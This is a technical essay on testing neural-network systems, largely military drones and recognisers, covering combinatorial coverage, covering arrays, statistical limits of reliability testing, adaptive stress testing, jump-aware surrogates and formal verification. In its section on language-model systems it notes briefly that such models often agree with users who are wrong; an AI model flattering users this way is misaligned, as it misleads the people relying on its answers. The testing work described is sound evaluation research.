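Lanus and Freeman's *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* describes a network trained on aerial or satellite images of aircraft in Southern California that did worse on images from Northern California. A network trained on the northern images lost no performance on the southern ones. SERC's *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020) puts the datasets at about 22,000 southern and 10,000 northern images, so the network that transferred without loss had less training data.

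Coverage correctly indicated which of the two directions, north to south or south to north, was worse. According to a 2024 talk by Lanus, Lee and Freeman, the northern images contained 98 per cent of the pairs in the southern images, while the southern images contained only 88 per cent of the pairs in the northern images. But with only two directions to compare, a random guess would have been right half the time.

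The evidence on using coverage to choose extra training images is mixed. For the aircraft, adding a few target images that filled gaps in coverage improved accuracy more than adding the same number chosen at random. For the digits, Cody and colleagues found that retraining on uncovered images alone brought no improvement, and that mixing them into a random sample lowered accuracy. They suggest that a network may not learn enough about ordinary images from unusual ones.

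Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, tried to make coverage more reliable by choosing better factors. Metric learning transforms data so that examples of different classes are further apart. They tested three versions of it on six small datasets, on subjects such as wine and breast cancer. They used simple classifiers instead of neural networks. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the best version increased the difference in coverage between correctly and incorrectly classified cases. On the rice grain dataset, it reduced the difference in all three comparisons.

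These results are hard to apply to a fielded system for two reasons. First, the transformations were learned from all the data, including the correct labels of the test cases, and testers would not have correct labels for new field data. Second, the size of the groups may explain some of the differences. A classifier with 92 per cent accuracy on the breast cancer data makes about 9 errors in 114 test cases, and those 9 cases will usually contain fewer combinations than the other 105 even if the errors are random.

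### Leaving a condition out of training

Lanus and Freeman also describe an experiment to find out which conditions matter enough to include in a coverage calculation. Researchers left one condition or combination out of the training data, trained a network from scratch and tested it on images with and without the missing condition. They kept the amount of training data and the network's design the same.

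The images were satellite photographs of aircraft. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model for success rates, to the results. The 2024 talk reports p-values for precision (the share of detections that were correct) and recall (the share of aircraft found). A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
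| Type of natural landscape | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Satellite's viewing angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

With five conditions and three measures of performance (the other was the F1 score), there were 15 chances of a false positive. A strict correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0033, and only landscape and hour of day remain significant. This agrees with the driving studies in which a few conditions accounted for most of the effect, but p-values don't show how large an effect is. Also, aircraft in the same photograph share many conditions, so treating them as independent would make the p-values too small.

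This experiment is closer to a military tester's problem than the mixture experiment, because landscape and time of day are operating conditions. But it still changed the network in every comparison, so it shows which gaps in the training data matter and doesn't measure how a finished recogniser performs as those conditions vary.

### Combining cheap tests with realistic ones

Experiments on driving images by Arif and colleagues and by Li, Cao and colleagues kept the networks fixed, varied the image changes or weather, and compared predictions with actual results. They are therefore more direct evidence for design of experiments (DOE) than any of the training experiments. Military examples have often been less complete. For example, the Institute for Defense Analyses' catalogue, the *Test Science Research Document Library*, includes a 2024 paper that demonstrates test methods for AI-supported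 data systems on a notional test.

In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) from Purdue University, Virginia Tech and DOT&E wanted to combine evidence from tests at several levels of fidelity, meaning how closely a test represents actual use. They worked with real drone video, and their system detected people or vehicles, followed them between frames and plotted their positions on a map.

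One study tested how well neural networks detect people and vehicles. For people, it compared the original video with two kinds of blurred video. For vehicles, it compared a cheap drone with one that had a sharper camera and better viewing angles. The study also varied the amount of training data and two training settings, and recorded the F1 score. Because the two drones differed in several ways, the study could not attribute a difference in detection to camera resolution alone.

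Their most useful finding, from a map of the errors, was that most missed and incorrect detections were near the edges of the frame. A test plan with range, haze and camouflage as factors would not have included position in the frame. Testers could add it as a factor in the next experiment, or fly so that important targets stay near the centre.

Seif and colleagues fitted no model that combined the levels of fidelity, and so had no predictions to check. A simple version would write live performance as simulated performance plus a correction:

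f_live(x) = f_sim(x) + d(x)

Testers could run the simulation thousands of times and use a few flights to estimate the correction d. This reduces the number of flights only if d is simpler than the live response. In the earlier haze example, suppose the simulation's detection probabilities are 0.02 too high at short range in clear air, at short range in haze and at long range in clear air. Testers who flew only these three combinations would subtract 0.02 everywhere. If the simulation misses the interaction between range and haze and gives 0.80 for long range in haze, they would predict 0.78, although the true probability is 0.50.

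### Factors for systems that use language models

Tests of language models require a different list of factors, because operating conditions include what people ask and which documents the system searches. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), a survey by a former chief evaluator for the US Army, lists factors for systems that retrieve passages from a collection of documents and give them to a language model to answer a question.

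| Source of variation | Examples of factors |
|---|---|
| User | Experience, workload, time available |
| Question | Typing errors, jargon, false assumptions, number of instructions |
| Documents | File type, scan quality, tables, contradictory or obsolete content |
| Answer required | One document or several, a correction of the user, "I don't know" |

O'Brien recommends pairs of questions that differ in one respect, such as a typing error or the order of two related facts. She also recommends including enough questions whose correct answer is "no" or is missing from the documents, because language models often agree with users who are wrong. These are controlled comparisons on a fixed system, so they would be directly relevant to performance in use. The survey collects findings from other studies but reports no experiment of its own, so it can't show whether a few factors dominate or whether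 factors combine simply.

She warns that even a simple system soon has too many factors to test. Her lists for questions and documents alone contain 26 factors, which would make 67 million combinations at two levels each. A 64-run fractional factorial could separate the 26 main effects from all the two-factor interactions, but only if interactions of three or more factors were negligible. There is no strong reason to assume they are in a system where a typing error, an obsolete document and a badly scanned table might together produce a wrong answer.

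Her list also includes some responses among the factors. Testers can choose a question that requires two documents, but they can't set whether the answer is correct or consistent. Between trials, they also have to clear the model's record of the conversation, as with a controller's memory.

Using another language model to score the answers can create false effects. Suppose a system answers 90 per cent of questions correctly from both short and long documents. If the scoring model misjudges 5 per cent of answers about short documents and 15 per cent about long ones, the system will appear to score 86 and 78 per cent. The experiment would show an eight-point effect of document length caused entirely by scoring errors. O'Brien prefers a panel of human experts for complex answers. If that is too expensive for every run, testers can have the panel score a sample at each document length and use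 it to estimate the scoring model's error rate at that length.

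## When does the number of conditions exceed any feasible design?

O'Brien's 26 factors for questions and documents, at two levels each, have 67 million combinations. The number of combinations grows much faster with three levels. *Improved Strength Four Covering Arrays with Three Symbols* (Maity, Akhtar and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of 20 factors at three levels, with 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 combinations. Running each combination once would take about 110 years at one run a second, or 955,000 years at ten flights a day.

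A full factorial with k factors at v levels each takes vᵏ runs, so a budget of B runs covers at most log B / log v factors. The table gives the largest whole number of factors for three budgets.

| Runs available | Two levels | Three levels | Six levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 million | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| 1 billion | 29 | 18 | 11 |

Increasing the number of runs from 500 to a billion makes room for only 13 more three-level factors if every combination is tested. Whether 20 factors are too many depends on how much time and money each run takes. A simple simulator that completes 10,000 runs a second could run all 3.5 billion combinations in four days, but with ten more factors it would take 650 years.

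### How slowly covering arrays grow

A covering array needs far fewer runs because each run tests many small combinations at once. Twenty factors contain 4,845 sets of four, and each set has 3⁴ = 81 combinations of levels, or 392,445 in all. A single run includes 4,845 of these, one from each set, so including them all takes at least 81 runs. The sizes in the table come from *Using Grid Computing for Constructing Ternary Covering Arrays*, which reports small arrays for three-level factors found by computer search.

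| Factors | All combinations | Every pair (t = 2) | Every three (t = 3) | Every four (t = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 11 | 33 | 81 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 14 | 45 | 165 |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 15 | 59 | 330 |
| 50 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 21 | 101 | 528 |
| 100 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 22 | 133 | 669 |

Maity and colleagues later cut the 330 runs for 20 factors to 303. In most cases nobody knows how small an array can be. Charles Colbourn, a mathematician at Arizona State University, maintained the standard tables of the smallest known arrays until he retired. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, reports that the tables disappeared from the university's website in 2025. Archived copies survive, but they give only each array's size and a hint of how to construct it.

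*Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays* (Forbes, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) gives about t × vᵗ × log(vk) as the most runs an array needs for k factors with v levels each. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, each doubling of k adds the same number of runs to this limit. Extra levels add far more. With t = 4, the paper's program needs 358 runs for 20 three-level factors and 714 for 100. For six-level factors, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* gives 6,015 and 12,085 runs from the same program. Going from 20 factors to 100 therefore about doubles the array, while going from three levels to six makes it about 17 times as large. Testers who divide range, haze and every other factor into narrower bands, to guard against a jump inside a band, will need many more runs. Raising t also increases the number sharply. For 20 three-level factors, published arrays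 have about 1,260 runs for t = 5 and 4,400 for t = 6.

The saving depends on no failure needing more than t factors, and there is still little evidence for this assumption in neural networks. An array of 303 runs contains fewer than one in ten million of all possible combinations. It includes every combination of settings for any four factors, but at most 42 per cent of those for any six and 0.5 per cent of those for any ten.

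A covering array does not explore the factor space much more widely than the same number of random runs. A random run contains any given four-factor combination with probability 1/81, so 303 random runs all miss it with probability (80/81)³⁰³, or 2.3 per cent. The array also includes the 9,100 or so combinations that the random runs would miss, which matters if one of them causes a failure.

Testers with a smaller budget can accept incomplete coverage. For 25 three-level factors, Maity and colleagues constructed a set of 153 runs that includes 93 per cent of the four-factor combinations, while the smallest array they knew of that includes them all has 363 runs. Choosing 153 runs at random would include 85 per cent. Maity and colleagues interpret the 93 per cent as the probability that no interaction of up to four factors can cause a failure. This is too generous, because a system may have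 several faults. If ten four-factor combinations cause failures and are scattered at random, the chance that the test includes all ten is 0.93¹⁰, or 48 per cent.

Some runs in an array may also be impossible, such as a flight at midnight with the sun 60° above the horizon. Deleting that run would remove any other combinations that appear nowhere else, so testers have to account for such restrictions when they construct the array.

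### How small failures escape

If failures fill a share p of the space, n random runs will include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1/10,000, 100 runs have about a 1 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) of including a failure. A 50 per cent chance requires about 6,900 runs, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 30,000.

The share of the space that a failure fills depends on how many factors it involves. The table assumes that each factor has three levels and that the failure requires one particular level of each factor involved.

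| Factors involved | Share of the space | Chance of discovery in 100 random runs | In 10,000 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1/81 | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 1/729 | 13% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 1/6,561 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 10 | 1/59,049 | 0.2% | 16% |

A failure can also be hard to find when it involves only two factors. Suppose the drone's recogniser fails only when the range is in a 10 m band of a 2 km span and the sun angle is in a 1° band of a 50° span. This region fills 1/200 × 1/50 = 1/10,000 of the space. A covering array with three ranges and three sun angles would include all nine pairs but almost certainly miss the region.

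### Three million runs without a failure

Testers often want to know how much they can conclude from a series of successes. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is below 5 per cent when np is greater than ln 20, or about 3. Testers who see n successes in a row can therefore rule out a failure rate above 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. At ten flights a day, it takes a month to get the 300 successes needed to show, at that confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 100. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million successes, or 820 years of flights. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million runs in total.

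The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A system whose failure rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5 per cent chance of completing three million runs without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its failure rate must be no higher than about one in 28 million.

A system with a low failure rate can still have failures that a determined search can find. In *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They randomly altered each of 1,000 images 10,000 times, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 15 per cent of its full range. They found no errors by either network on 734 of the images. By the 3/n rule, the error rate for any one of these images was probably below three in 10,000 such alterations.

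For 50 of those images, Ma and colleagues then used a mathematical solver to find small alterations that would produce chosen on-off patterns in pairs of artificial neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. Between 0.3 and 10 per cent of the resulting images caused an error, depending on the layers involved. The comparison somewhat understates how well random testing works, because they had kept only the images for which it found no errors. It still shows that a network can pass 10,000 tests around a single image and have errors there that those tests missed.

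Software engineers knew the limits of this kind of testing long before modern neural networks. Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software because it would take an impractical number of tests. Civil aviation commonly aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

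Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which estimate how fast failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, but they found that these models still need too much testing. The second is to run separately written programs together. If each of two programs fails once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Checking it directly would mean observing joint failures, which are too rare to test for.

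Self-driving cars have the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the 3/n rule with miles in place of runs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

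Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. A Bayesian calculation gives a similar impression. Suppose testers initially consider every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n runs without a failure, the probability that the next m runs will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If m equals n and n is large, this is close to one half. A drone that has completed 1,000 missions without a failure therefore has only about an even chance of completing the next 1,000 without one, unless testers have some other reason to trust it.

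### Why counting understates the problem

All these calculations take the list of factors as given. Testers could run all 3.5 billion combinations of 20 three-level factors and learn nothing about the effect of a twenty-first that stayed constant. For example, the MSTAR radar collection has only one physical vehicle for most types, so testers cannot use it to measure how much results vary between individual vehicles of those types. Testers can add a missing three-level factor only if they suspect it matters, and adding it triples the number of combinations.

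Even a complete list of named factors leaves out most of what a camera records. A black-and-white camera with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can produce 256^1,000,000 different images, a number with 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless static, but a single design point, such as "tank, 3 km, hazy, low sun", covers an enormous number of realistic images, and one success at that point samples only one of them.

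The 3/n rule also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Suppose that no condition is more than w times as common in the field as in the test. Then

failure rate in the field ≤ w × failure rate in the test

Testers might include haze with a low sun in one run in 1,000, while the enemy attacks in those conditions one time in ten. The conditions are then 100 times as common in the field as in the test, so w is 100, and three million successful runs guarantee only that the failure rate in the field is below one in 10,000. If the test left out a condition that occurs in the field, no value of w is large enough, and the runs no longer guarantee any limit on the failure rate. Testers also can't calculate w unless they know how common each condition will be in the field.

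Testers have to start counting runs again each time the network is retrained. If engineers release a new version every month and testers can make 3,000 runs in that time, a year without failures shows that each of the 12 versions has a failure rate below one in 1,000. Testers could combine the 36,000 runs to get a limit of one in 12,000, but only if they assume that no update makes the network worse. Sparrow and colleagues therefore want test ranges and instruments that can support regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after each change.

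Testers can sometimes keep part of the old evidence. On any input, a new version can fail only if the old version also failed or the two gave different answers, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Testers can compare two recognisers on millions of recorded images, because measuring disagreement doesn't require labelling the correct answers. If the old version fails on at most one image in 1,000 and the versions disagree on 2 per cent of images, the new version fails on at most 2.1 per cent. The true figure could be much lower, since many disagreements may be corrections, but testers would have to check a sample of them to find out. The method works less well for a control network, because a different command would have led to images that aren't in the recording.

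### What simulation changes

Simulation makes many of these numbers feasible. At ten runs a second, three million runs take three and a half days. Complicated simulations are slower, particularly if they include the vehicle's real computer and must run in real time. If each mission lasts ten minutes, three million missions take 57 years on one simulator, or three weeks on 1,000. Testers can also repeat the whole set after each retraining, which they could not do with live flights.

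A simulator contains only the factors that its programmers included. If every simulated lens is clean, millions of runs will not show the effect of dust on the lens or give anyone a reason to suspect it. Once somebody does suspect it, adding dust to the simulator may be much cheaper than arranging flights in dusty conditions.

Differences between simulated and real sensor data are a particular problem for perception networks. An image that looks realistic to a person may still have the wrong sensor noise, blur or fine texture, and the network may respond to any of these. Simulated tests can therefore overstate or understate performance. The recogniser may find simulated tanks easily because their outlines are unnaturally clean, or miss them because it was trained on real photographs. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook lists realism among the main problems with test data.

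Live flights therefore still limit what testers can claim. Suppose they can reproduce each flight's conditions in the simulator. A live run can fail only if its simulated counterpart fails or the simulator wrongly predicts success, so

live failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of wrongly predicted successes

Three million successful simulated runs limit the first term to one in a million. If testers then make 300 live flights and find no wrongly predicted successes, they can limit the second term only to one in 100. The sum is slightly above the one-in-100 limit that 300 successful flights would give without any simulation. Lowering the limit to about one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 matched flights, regardless of how many simulated runs were added. Simulation is more useful for finding failures, because testers can try to reproduce a suspicious result with a few well-chosen flights.

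## How can testers look for failures between the design points?

A designed experiment usually fixes every run in advance. When many runs are practical, as in a simulator, testers can use each result to choose where to test next. They can also fit a surrogate model that allows for jumps in the system's response, or use the network's weights to calculate what outputs it can produce over a whole region of inputs.

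### Letting each result choose the next test

Suppose testers simulate the drone's recogniser at ranges of 1 to 3 km and sun angles of 20° to 60°. They record the margin, which is the network's score for "tank" minus the threshold for reporting one. A negative margin is a miss. The margin is more useful here than a record of hits and misses, because it shows which hits were narrow. The testers don't know it, but the true margin is

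m = 0.30 − 0.40 × max(0, 1 − |r − 2.3| − |s − 33|/20)

where r is the range in kilometres and s is the sun angle in degrees. The margin is 0.30 in most conditions and falls steadily to −0.10 at 2.3 km and 33°. The recogniser misses the tank in about 3 per cent of the conditions.

The testers start with a grid of nine runs and pick the one with the lowest margin. From there, they change one factor at a time by a fixed step. If the lowest new margin is lower than the current one, they move to that point. Otherwise, they halve the step.

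| Stage | New runs | Lowest new margin | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of three ranges and three sun angles | 9 | 0.16 | 2 km, 40° |
| Steps of 500 m or 10° | 4 | 0.08 | 2 km, 30° |
| Same steps from the new point | 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 km, 30° |
| Same steps again | 2 | 0.24, no improvement | |
| Steps of 250 m or 5° | 4 | −0.02 | 2.25 km, 30° |

All nine runs in the original design passed. The search found a failure within 21 runs, whereas 21 random runs would have had about an even chance of including one.

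The search succeeded because the margin began to fall well before the failure. If the margin had stayed at 0.30 up to the edge of the failing region and then dropped, all nine original runs would have given the same result, and the testers would have had no reason to choose one search direction over another. This kind of search needs failures to affect the results around them, but it doesn't need sparsity or hierarchy. It can also stop at a small dip in the margin and miss a deeper one elsewhere, so testers usually start it from several places.

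### How much a search can miss

It is usually hard to tell how many failures a search has missed, because nobody knows how many exist. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* provides a rare check. Each tool in the competition receives a network and a property the network should have, then tries to find an input that violates the property or prove that none exists. For many of the networks, the best tools settled every case, so the number of violated properties is known.

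Two of the entrants relied heavily on search. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, spreading test points evenly over the allowed inputs and then running an optimiser from the most promising ones. SuperSimple uses the network's weights to calculate which small change to the input would bring it closest to a violation, makes that change and repeats.

| Networks tested | Properties with a known violation | Found by SobolBox | Found by SuperSimple |
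|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 47 | 42 | 38 |
| Sentence classifiers, 30 inputs | 662 | 203 | 662 |
| Networks with deliberately hidden violations | at least 45 | not entered | 0 |

SobolBox did much worse with 30 inputs than with five, though it also had only 20 seconds per property instead of about two minutes. SuperSimple found every violation in the sentence classifiers, which might have persuaded a tester that its method was reliable. But it found none of the violations in the last row, which the creators of those problems had designed to be hard for this kind of search to find. Failures in an ordinary network are unlikely to be that hard to find, but when a search finds none, testers can't tell whether there are none or the search missed them.

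Any failure that a search finds proves that the tested system has a weakness, but finding none shows only that the system passed at the points tried. Testers can't apply the 3/n rule to those points because they didn't draw them at random from the conditions of use.

Testers can say more about the conditions between runs if they know how fast the margin can change. In the example, it never changes by more than 0.40 per kilometre or 0.02 per degree of sun angle. A run with a margin of 0.30 therefore rules out a miss within 750 m of that point at the same sun angle. But that limit comes from a formula the testers don't have, and the limits they can easily calculate for a deep network are usually far too large to be useful.

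### Finding the most likely failure

For a control network, one test is a whole sequence of events, such as the gusts and sensor errors during a flight. A search that looks only for a crash will tend to find absurd ones, such as a flight with a record gust every second. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a method that looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

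maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ being a failure

Here s is the simulation's state at each step, a is the disturbance the search chooses, and P is the probability of the whole sequence.

The method needs only a simulator that can reset, advance one step under a chosen disturbance, and signal that a failure has occurred or time has run out. A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. Suppose the drone would crash after either one extreme gust, with a probability of one in 10,000, or three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. The three moderate gusts together are ten times as likely as the extreme one, so the program should learn to choose them.

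According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), researchers introduced the method to look for mid-air collisions in tests of a prototype collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars, using a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it did so more efficiently. Once such a network is trained, testers can run it again to generate scenarios.

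In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first found failures in a crude simulator, then used each one as an example to train a network to cause a similar failure in a realistic simulator. This took significantly fewer steps in the realistic simulator than searching there from the start. Lee also describes a version of adaptive stress testing that looks for sequences in which one system fails and another doesn't. Testers could use it after retraining a controller to find situations that the old controller handled and the new one doesn't.

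Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method tends to produce failures that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same type repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures. This helps with the types of failure that testers can describe, but testers may not think of every type.

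The probability of the most likely failure is also a poor guide to the overall failure rate. The most likely crash might have a probability of one in a million per flight, while 10,000 other crashes are each half as likely. Together, those other crashes would happen in about one flight in 200. The probabilities come from the testers' own model of gusts and sensor errors, so a mistake in that model can change which failure appears most likely.

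### Surrogates that allow for a jump

A search gives testers a list of failures, but a commander may want a map of where the system works. An ordinary Gaussian process produces a smooth map, which can be wrong on both sides of a jump in performance. Suppose the recogniser's detection probability is 0.90 up to 1.85 km and 0.30 beyond that. Testers measure it without error at 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0 km, then fit a Gaussian process with an average of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.61 between neighbouring tests.

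| Range | True detection probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 km | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1.6 km | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1.9 km | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 2.0 km | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2.4 km | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 2.8 km | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The surrogate puts the middle of the drop at 2.0 km, which is 150 m too far. It also predicts better performance at 1.6 km than the testers measured anywhere. A shorter correlation distance would not fix this, because the predictions would then move towards 0.60 between every pair of tests.

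A surrogate that allows for jumps divides the factor space into regions and fits a separate smooth function in each. Here it could fit 0.90 and 0.30 as two levels and predict correctly everywhere except between 1.8 and 2.2 km. It cannot locate the drop within that gap. The testers can do so by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining gap, and five such tests would locate the drop to within 12.5 m. If the position of the drop depends on three other factors, and they repeat the search at every combination of ten values of each, they need 5,000 tests.

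*Bayesian treed Gaussian process models with an application to computer modeling* (2007) makes the divisions with a decision tree, where each cut is at one value of one factor, such as a range of 2 km. The data rarely determine exactly where to cut, so the model averages over many possible trees. Averaging smooths the predictions near a jump again, but it also widens the stated uncertainty there, which is a useful warning to testers. *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions* (2021) introduced the "jump" Gaussian process, which makes each prediction from nearby results that appear to be on the same side of the jump as the point being predicted. On four artificial surfaces with two factors, it was more accurate near the boundaries than a local Gaussian process that used all the nearby results.

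*Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) splits the modelling of jumps into simpler steps. The method first sorts the measured outputs into a high group and a low group, ignoring the test conditions. It then trains a classifier to predict the probability that the output at any setting belongs to the high group, and gives this probability to a Gaussian process as an extra factor. Two settings on opposite sides of a jump are then far apart on the extra factor, even if they are close together in range and sun angle.

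They compared five methods on an artificial surface with two factors and a curved boundary. In each of 100 trials, they fitted the models to a random 90 per cent of 10,201 points and predicted the rest. Their method was the most accurate in 96 trials. This is good evidence that the extra factor helps when data are plentiful. But each fit used about 9,200 results for two factors, far more than a flight test could provide. The method also assumes that the response has only two levels.

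Adjetey and She (2025) say in *Mind the Jumps* that tree-based methods suit problems with about five factors or fewer, and that methods based on nearby results have trouble close to a boundary. Their own method gives less weight to nearby results that don't fit the local pattern, and they report that it works with hundreds of factors. It still assumes that the response is continuous within each region. They also give an example from a conventional system, a NASA booster whose lift on re-entry can change abruptly when its speed or angle changes slightly. Surrogates of this kind were therefore useful to aerospace engineers before anyone applied them to neural networks.

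Testers can also use a surrogate to choose the next test. *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces* (2018) applies this approach to a simulated heart cell. Choosing points where the surrogate was most uncertain reduced the error faster than choosing them at random. After about 400 points, most new ones fell near the boundary and the improvement slowed.

None of these surrogates can reveal a failure region that contains no tests, so testers have to assume that failure regions are few and that each is large enough to contain several tests. This assumption is wrong if failures occur intermittently throughout the factor space, as the Department of Defense warns they may.

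### Calculating bounds from the weights

Formal verification uses a network's weights to prove what its output can be for every input in a stated region. Suppose a very small network has two inputs, with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1. It has two artificial neurons and one score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

The testers want to prove that the score always exceeds a threshold of 0.4. The simplest method is to calculate the lowest and highest value of each part in turn. The first neuron's output must be between 1.5 and 3, and the second's between 0 and 1.5. The score is therefore between 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the property because the lower bound is below 0.4.

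The bound is loose because it combines the lowest value of h₁, which occurs only at x₁ = 1, with the highest value of h₂, which occurs only at x₁ = 2. Splitting the region reduces this error. When x₁ is between 1 and 1.5, h₁ is at least 1.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. When x₁ is between 1.5 and 2, h₁ is at least 2 and h₂ is at most 1.5, so the score is again at least 0.5. The two halves cover the whole region, so this proves the property for all of its infinitely many inputs without running any tests.

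Better methods keep track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. Neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ goes below zero in this region, so the "max" has no effect and the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Its exact range is therefore 1 to 2. In a larger network, the value inside a neuron's "max" may be above zero for some inputs and below zero for others. The leading tools approximate such neurons with straight-line bounds. If the bounds are too loose, the tools split the problem into two cases, one for each sign of that value. Each split can double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially.

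### How large a network can these tools handle?

The Department of Defense's AI guidebook says that formal methods can sometimes bound a network's worst-case error, and cites a 2018 example with 10,000 neurons. Tools have improved a great deal since then. The winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding violations in 1,182. The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets. The table gives some of α,β-CROWN's results for vision networks.

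| Network | Size | What could vary | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million weights | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 52 × 52-pixel images | Pixel values | 66 of 72 |
| Two vision transformers | About 70,000 weights | Each pixel by 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | 7 layers | Each pixel by 1/255 to 8/255 | 38 of 60 |
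| Classifiers of indoor objects | Up to 7.4 million weights | Camera position by about 0.01 mm, or a tiny rotation | 99 of 100 |

The tool has no single size limit. It settled every case for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but not every case for transformers with about 70,000. One reason is that it had an average of 20 minutes per case for VGG-16 and only 100 seconds for the transformers. The type of network, its training and the size of the region also matter. In addition, the developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the transformer cases, had removed the easier ones, and the researcher who proposed the provable classifiers had chosen many of those cases because they were hard.

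Training a network to make proofs easier can lower its accuracy. The classifiers trained to tolerate changes of 8/255 in every pixel recognised only about 57 per cent of ordinary small photographs correctly. Verification tools could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for about 35 per cent of the photographs.

Language models are even harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to verify that GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, would keep predicting the same next word fragment when its internal representation of the input changed slightly. It certified 20 of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, chosen because it gave no wrong certificates in the paper's checks. Those checks are experimental evidence that the factor is large enough, but they don't prove it.

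Verification tools also have faults. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid example to support it, and one gave 94 such answers. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a fielded computer rounds its results. A small rounding difference can change the answer when a network is near the boundary between satisfying and violating a property.

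### Which properties can testers state?

Testers need to describe the region and the property mathematically. They can write "each pixel may change by 1/255", but nobody has an exact formula that covers every image of a tank in haze. The competition's older specification language could not compare the outputs of two networks. Its 2026 replacement can, and it also handles nonlinear formulas, but testers still have to supply the formula for an operating condition such as haze.

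The indoor-object problems come closer to a real operating condition because they involve a moving camera. Each problem covers a region of images in which every pixel can vary independently, within limits set by how much it could change as the camera moves up to about 0.01 mm either way. The region includes many images that no camera position would produce, so a violation found there may not be possible in practice. The regions are also so small that covering one metre of movement along a single line would take about 50,000 of them, for one object seen from one direction.

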